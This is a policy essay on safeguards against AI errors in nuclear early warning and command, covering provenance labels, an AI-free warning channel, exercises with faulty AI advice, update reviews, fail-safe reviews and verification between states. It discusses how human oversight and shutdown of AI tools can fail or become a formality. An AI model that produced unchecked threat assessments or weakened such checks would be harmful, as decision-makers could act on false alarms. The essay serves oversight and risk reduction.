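The inventory could become a formality if each office decides for itself what counts as AI. An office could call its model "advanced analytics" and leave it off the inventory. Offices should instead have to state on the form whether each program was trained on examples.

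### Labels that show where an assessment came from

An inventory helps auditors, but an officer on an emergency call needs to know whether AI helped produce the assessment they have just heard. A label on the assessment could list the sensors, the model and its version, and whether a person had checked the original readings. Labels would be most useful for showing when advisers who seem to agree independently have all relied on the same model.

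The Defense Innovation Unit partly applied this idea when it requested software that records where its data came from. The best evidence for the idea comes from intelligence gathered from human sources. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts thought they had good evidence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Almost all of it came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Clear labels would have shown how much of the evidence depended on him, though they would not have revealed the lie.

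Labels would require changing old software so that it preserved the data's history each time it merged two sources. They could also become so common that people ignored them. If staff use AI to correct the grammar of every report, every report will carry the label "AI-assisted". Labels should distinguish a model that tidied a sentence from one that identified a missile. Officers would also have to read the labels aloud, since the president hears much of the briefing by phone.

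### One warning channel without AI

Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, proposes that leaders always be able to check AI's conclusions against independent sources, and that warning systems still work if the AI fails. A second screen would meet both conditions if only rule-based software processed its satellite and radar readings. It would help show when an AI layer has misread both sensors or a filter has hidden a real missile.

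The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are the best evidence that such a channel can work, because officers used direct sensor data to reject them. But there were only a few of these alarms, and some looked obviously wrong.

Higgins also suggests using several AI algorithms trained on different data. This would probably catch some errors, but it is a poor substitute for a channel without AI because different models often make the same mistakes.

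The military would have to maintain two sets of software and find people to watch both. Keeping one extra officer at a screen around the clock takes about five people. The check could become a formality if that officer sees the AI's answer first and looks for reasons to agree with it, so the officer should write an assessment before seeing the AI's. Auditors would also have to check the whole route from the antenna to the screen.

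### Exercises with missing or bad advice

Exercises with the AI switched off would show whether officers can still do the work themselves, and others in which it gives deliberately wrong output would test whether they trust it too much.

Some experimental evidence supports the second kind. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a decision aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but the training did not completely solve the problem. This was a small laboratory study, and nuclear officers might respond differently.

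The most realistic exercise would put a believable false attack on the real warning screens, as NORAD did by accident in November 1979. Airport security can test its staff this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans during ordinary shifts. A nuclear warning center would need separate equipment, which costs money and makes the test less realistic.

Exercises can also easily be too obvious. If the AI always fails at the announced time by reporting 10,000 missiles, officers will learn to recognize the exercise rather than to question the AI.

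### A review whenever something changes

Su and colleagues, at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), propose principles for thorough testing and regular review of AI in nuclear settings. A rule like aviation's, which requires a new analysis after every change, would go further and prevent an update from expanding what a model does unnoticed.

Updates can also make a model worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent between its March and June versions. The model is long out of date, but retraining can still damage one ability while improving another.

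These reviews would conflict with the White House's order to make new models available "without delay". They could also be dangerous if they delayed a security fix, like the patch missing at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. One compromise would be to allow urgent fixes immediately but have their approval expire unless reviewers finish within, say, 30 days.

Managers could avoid the reviews by calling most updates "minor". New data sources might get no review at all, because an engineer can connect a model to a new database without changing the model.

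### More time to decide

All of these checks take time. Higgins argues that governments should use AI to give leaders more time for decisions. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could do the opposite by speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, argues in the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that greater speed could weaken human oversight of war plans and key decisions.

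Changing nuclear strategy would give a president much more time to decide than any software would. Higgins estimates that the American option to launch on warning, before enemy missiles land, may leave less than 20 minutes for the decision. A president who planned to wait for the missiles to land would not face that deadline. Waiting also helped expose the false alarm of October 1979.

A state that gives up launch on warning risks losing land-based missiles and parts of its command system before it can launch, and some governments won't accept that risk. Su and colleagues think shared concern about AI errors could lead to talks on launch on warning, though they note that nuclear states seem to be holding on to such policies more firmly.

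A promise to wait could also be empty. If planners still prepare mainly for a fast launch and officers still practice it, a frightened president will probably be offered that option.

### Fail-safe reviews

A nuclear fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent examination of how a country could use nuclear weapons by accident, by mistake or without authorization. It could check all six measures together.

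The main precedent is a committee that US Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chartered in the early 1990s, chaired by former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the committee examined weaknesses in nuclear command, the risk of war through misinterpretation, and devices that could destroy a missile after launch. To stay independent, it heard from experts outside government, used "red teams" that looked for weaknesses as an enemy would, and took account of dissenting views.

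The best-documented result is that the Navy added coded locks to the missile systems on its submarines, apparently by 1996 or 1997. Large parts of the report are still secret, so much less is public about what happened to its recommendations on command and communications. The locks do not prevent a launch if a false warning leads to a valid order.

In the defense act for fiscal 2022, Congress ordered a second review, this one of nuclear weapons, command systems and the network that warns of an attack. The European Leadership Network's *Nuclear Failsafe Review* expected publication in the summer of 2024, but NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* mentions only that the review ended that year and that Congress received a briefing. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well the review dealt with AI.

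Williams's 2026 proposal would extend these reviews to AI in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. She questions three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. If these assumptions are wrong, reviewers have to watch people use the system and test what happens when it is wrong, as well as read the design documents and confirm that a person has to approve the output.

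Access would be difficult to arrange. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* recommends an independent review at an appropriate level of secrecy, with input from scientists and private companies and oversight by Congress. A review of AI would need people who could see both secret war procedures and a supplier's private information about its model. Few people have both kinds of access or expertise. Murphy's *Two Black Boxes* calls for AI developers and nuclear policymakers to learn more about each other's fields. Until they do, a review team would probably need specialists from both fields, and the government would have to prevent suppliers from judging their own products.

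Fail-safe reviews also happen too rarely to keep up with model changes. The two American reviews finished 32 years apart, while a supplier may replace a model several times a year. A review could check whether the military examines each change properly, but it couldn't replace those examinations.

### Restrict AI first or improve the safeguards?

The organizations that propose safeguards disagree about how much AI governments should allow in the meantime. The European Leadership Network has called for a halt to high-risk uses until governments agree on a framework for assessing them. Su and colleagues think blanket bans are unlikely because governments want the military advantages. They suggest a narrower ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, though it might also have to cover vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons.

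They also suggest a shutdown mechanism for AI that becomes too dangerous. This would be useful for an autonomous weapon. For early warning, it would be safe only if the system still worked without the AI. Otherwise, switching the AI off during a crisis could leave officers unable to see what is happening.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a California nonprofit, concentrates more on communication and training. Su and colleagues cite its 2023 report for the idea of limiting AI in certain weapon systems and the advice to train policymakers and diplomats in AI. Cortino's *IST at STRATCOM* describes the institute's discussions with nuclear practitioners about its continuing research. IST is also developing CATALINK, a communications system meant to keep working in a crisis. Better communication can help leaders correct a false alarm, but it doesn't stop AI from causing one.

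The Arms Control Association wants international agreements to include practical safeguards, and is working with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network on a list of specific options. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* says the partners will test the options in tabletop exercises, first for the United States, and then ask experts whether they would suit other countries. That order is sensible because a safeguard designed around American procedures might make little sense in Pakistan. However, the exercises may not show how people would act in a real crisis, since players know that nobody will die if they are wrong.

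NTI's approach relies least on agreements, since each country can review its own systems without negotiating. That makes a review easier to start but gives other countries little reason to trust the result.

Su and colleagues report that officials from countries without nuclear weapons worried that a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control might make a human decision to use them seem legitimate. As a result, an updated US-led declaration on military AI left the promise out.

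### What could states learn about each other?

Software is much harder to inspect than missiles, which inspectors can count because they are large and hard to move secretly. A government could show inspectors one program and run another, and letting foreign experts read the real warning software would also help them fool it. Even missile counts have become rarer, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

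A cryptographic hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a file. Engineers could use one to show that a program is the same one inspectors saw. But somebody would have to inspect the program first, and the hash couldn't show whether another program also provides input to the decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) concludes that verification would remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections, and that agreements are therefore unlikely.

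Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that militaries adopt AI slowly enough for agreements to remain useful for years, and that governments can refer to civilian testing standards that are already partly public. Public standards would make an agreement easier to write but not much easier to check, because the test results would still be secret.

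Governments could still learn something from weaker measures.

| Measure | What it could establish | What it could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| National declaration | A specific commitment that leaks or later purchases might contradict | Whether the government has declared everything |
| Shared definitions | Whether both sides mean the same thing by "human control" | Whether either side has it |
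| Incident notice | One side's explanation of a failure or false alarm | Whether the explanation is true or complete |
| Joint exercise | Whether contact lines and agreed procedures work | How either side's secret AI behaves |

Declarations need precise wording. Su and colleagues quote the commander of Russia's missile forces, who said in 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". That is reassuring about 2024, but the word "currently" leaves room for the position to change.

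Agreeing on shared definitions is less ambitious and probably more achievable. The 1992 American committee suggested compiling a dictionary of command terms with Russia. A modern version could settle whether "NC3" includes an intelligence model used outside the nuclear forces.

Incident notices also have a precedent. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. Su and colleagues suggest hotlines for AI-related operations, perhaps between India and Pakistan. But a notice has to reach the right people. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a scientific rocket launched from Norway for a possible missile, although Norway had told the Russian government in advance.

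The United States and China are at an earlier stage. NTI reports that former US officials met Chinese experts and former officials in Beijing on November 9 and 10, 2026. They worked on principles for fail-safe reviews and discussed how to adapt them to AI. The participants spoke only for themselves, so the meeting did not commit either government.

### What if keeping AI out makes things worse?

Some former officials think excluding AI from early warning would be a mistake. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, says the slogan "no AI in NC3" is "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to be hugely beneficial for detecting attacks, but wants only the president to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, adds that faster detection could give a president more time to decide prudently.

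A strong objection to a complete ban is that a government that rejects a better detector might miss a real missile or believe a false alarm that AI would have caught. The best reply is that keeping one channel free of AI doesn't require a complete ban. The military could use AI in the other channel and compare the two. It would spend more money and perhaps lose a minute, but it would keep most of the benefit of AI.

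The comparison won't always help. If AI detects a faint missile that the older software in the AI-free channel misses, the disagreement will cast doubt on a correct warning. Engineers should therefore test which kinds of missile each channel can detect, and officers should know the results before a crisis.

Even if an opponent with more AI acts faster, its missiles won't fly faster, so the defender would have as much time after a launch as it has now. A country whose submarines can survive an attack also doesn't have to match the opponent's speed to retaliate. The opponent's AI is a more serious worry before a war, because it might help find submarines or mobile missile launchers. The answer is to hide or protect them better. Approving a launch more quickly would protect them only if the president was willing to launch before confirming an attack.

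### One alert, two arrangements

Suppose that at 2:00 a.m., a satellite registers sunlight reflected from clouds as five heat sources in western Russia. An AI tool combines the reading with intelligence reports and labels it a missile attack, with 94 percent confidence.

In a center with a nominal human check, an officer sees the label and a button marked "confirm". The original readings are on another page. The label fits a recent intelligence summary about Russian forces, but nothing on the screen shows that the same model wrote the summary. The officer presses the button at 2:02. At 2:04, the president hears that warning staff have confirmed a probable attack. Radar should detect any missiles at about 2:10, but its data will pass through the same AI tool.

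In a center with an independent channel, a second officer sees only the direct readings. She notices that the heat sources aren't moving like missiles and that another satellite doesn't detect them. At 2:03, before she has seen the AI's label, she writes that the attack is unconfirmed. The commander has to report both assessments and where the intelligence summary came from. At 2:05, the president hears that the AI tool reports an attack, that the direct readings don't support that, and that radar data no AI has processed should be available in about five minutes.

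The president could still order a launch in either case, but only the second briefing includes a good reason to wait. If the missiles had been real and bright enough for the older software to detect, the second officer would probably have confirmed them, and the check would have taken about a minute. If they had been real but too faint, she would have given the president the same reason to wait, even though an attack was under way.
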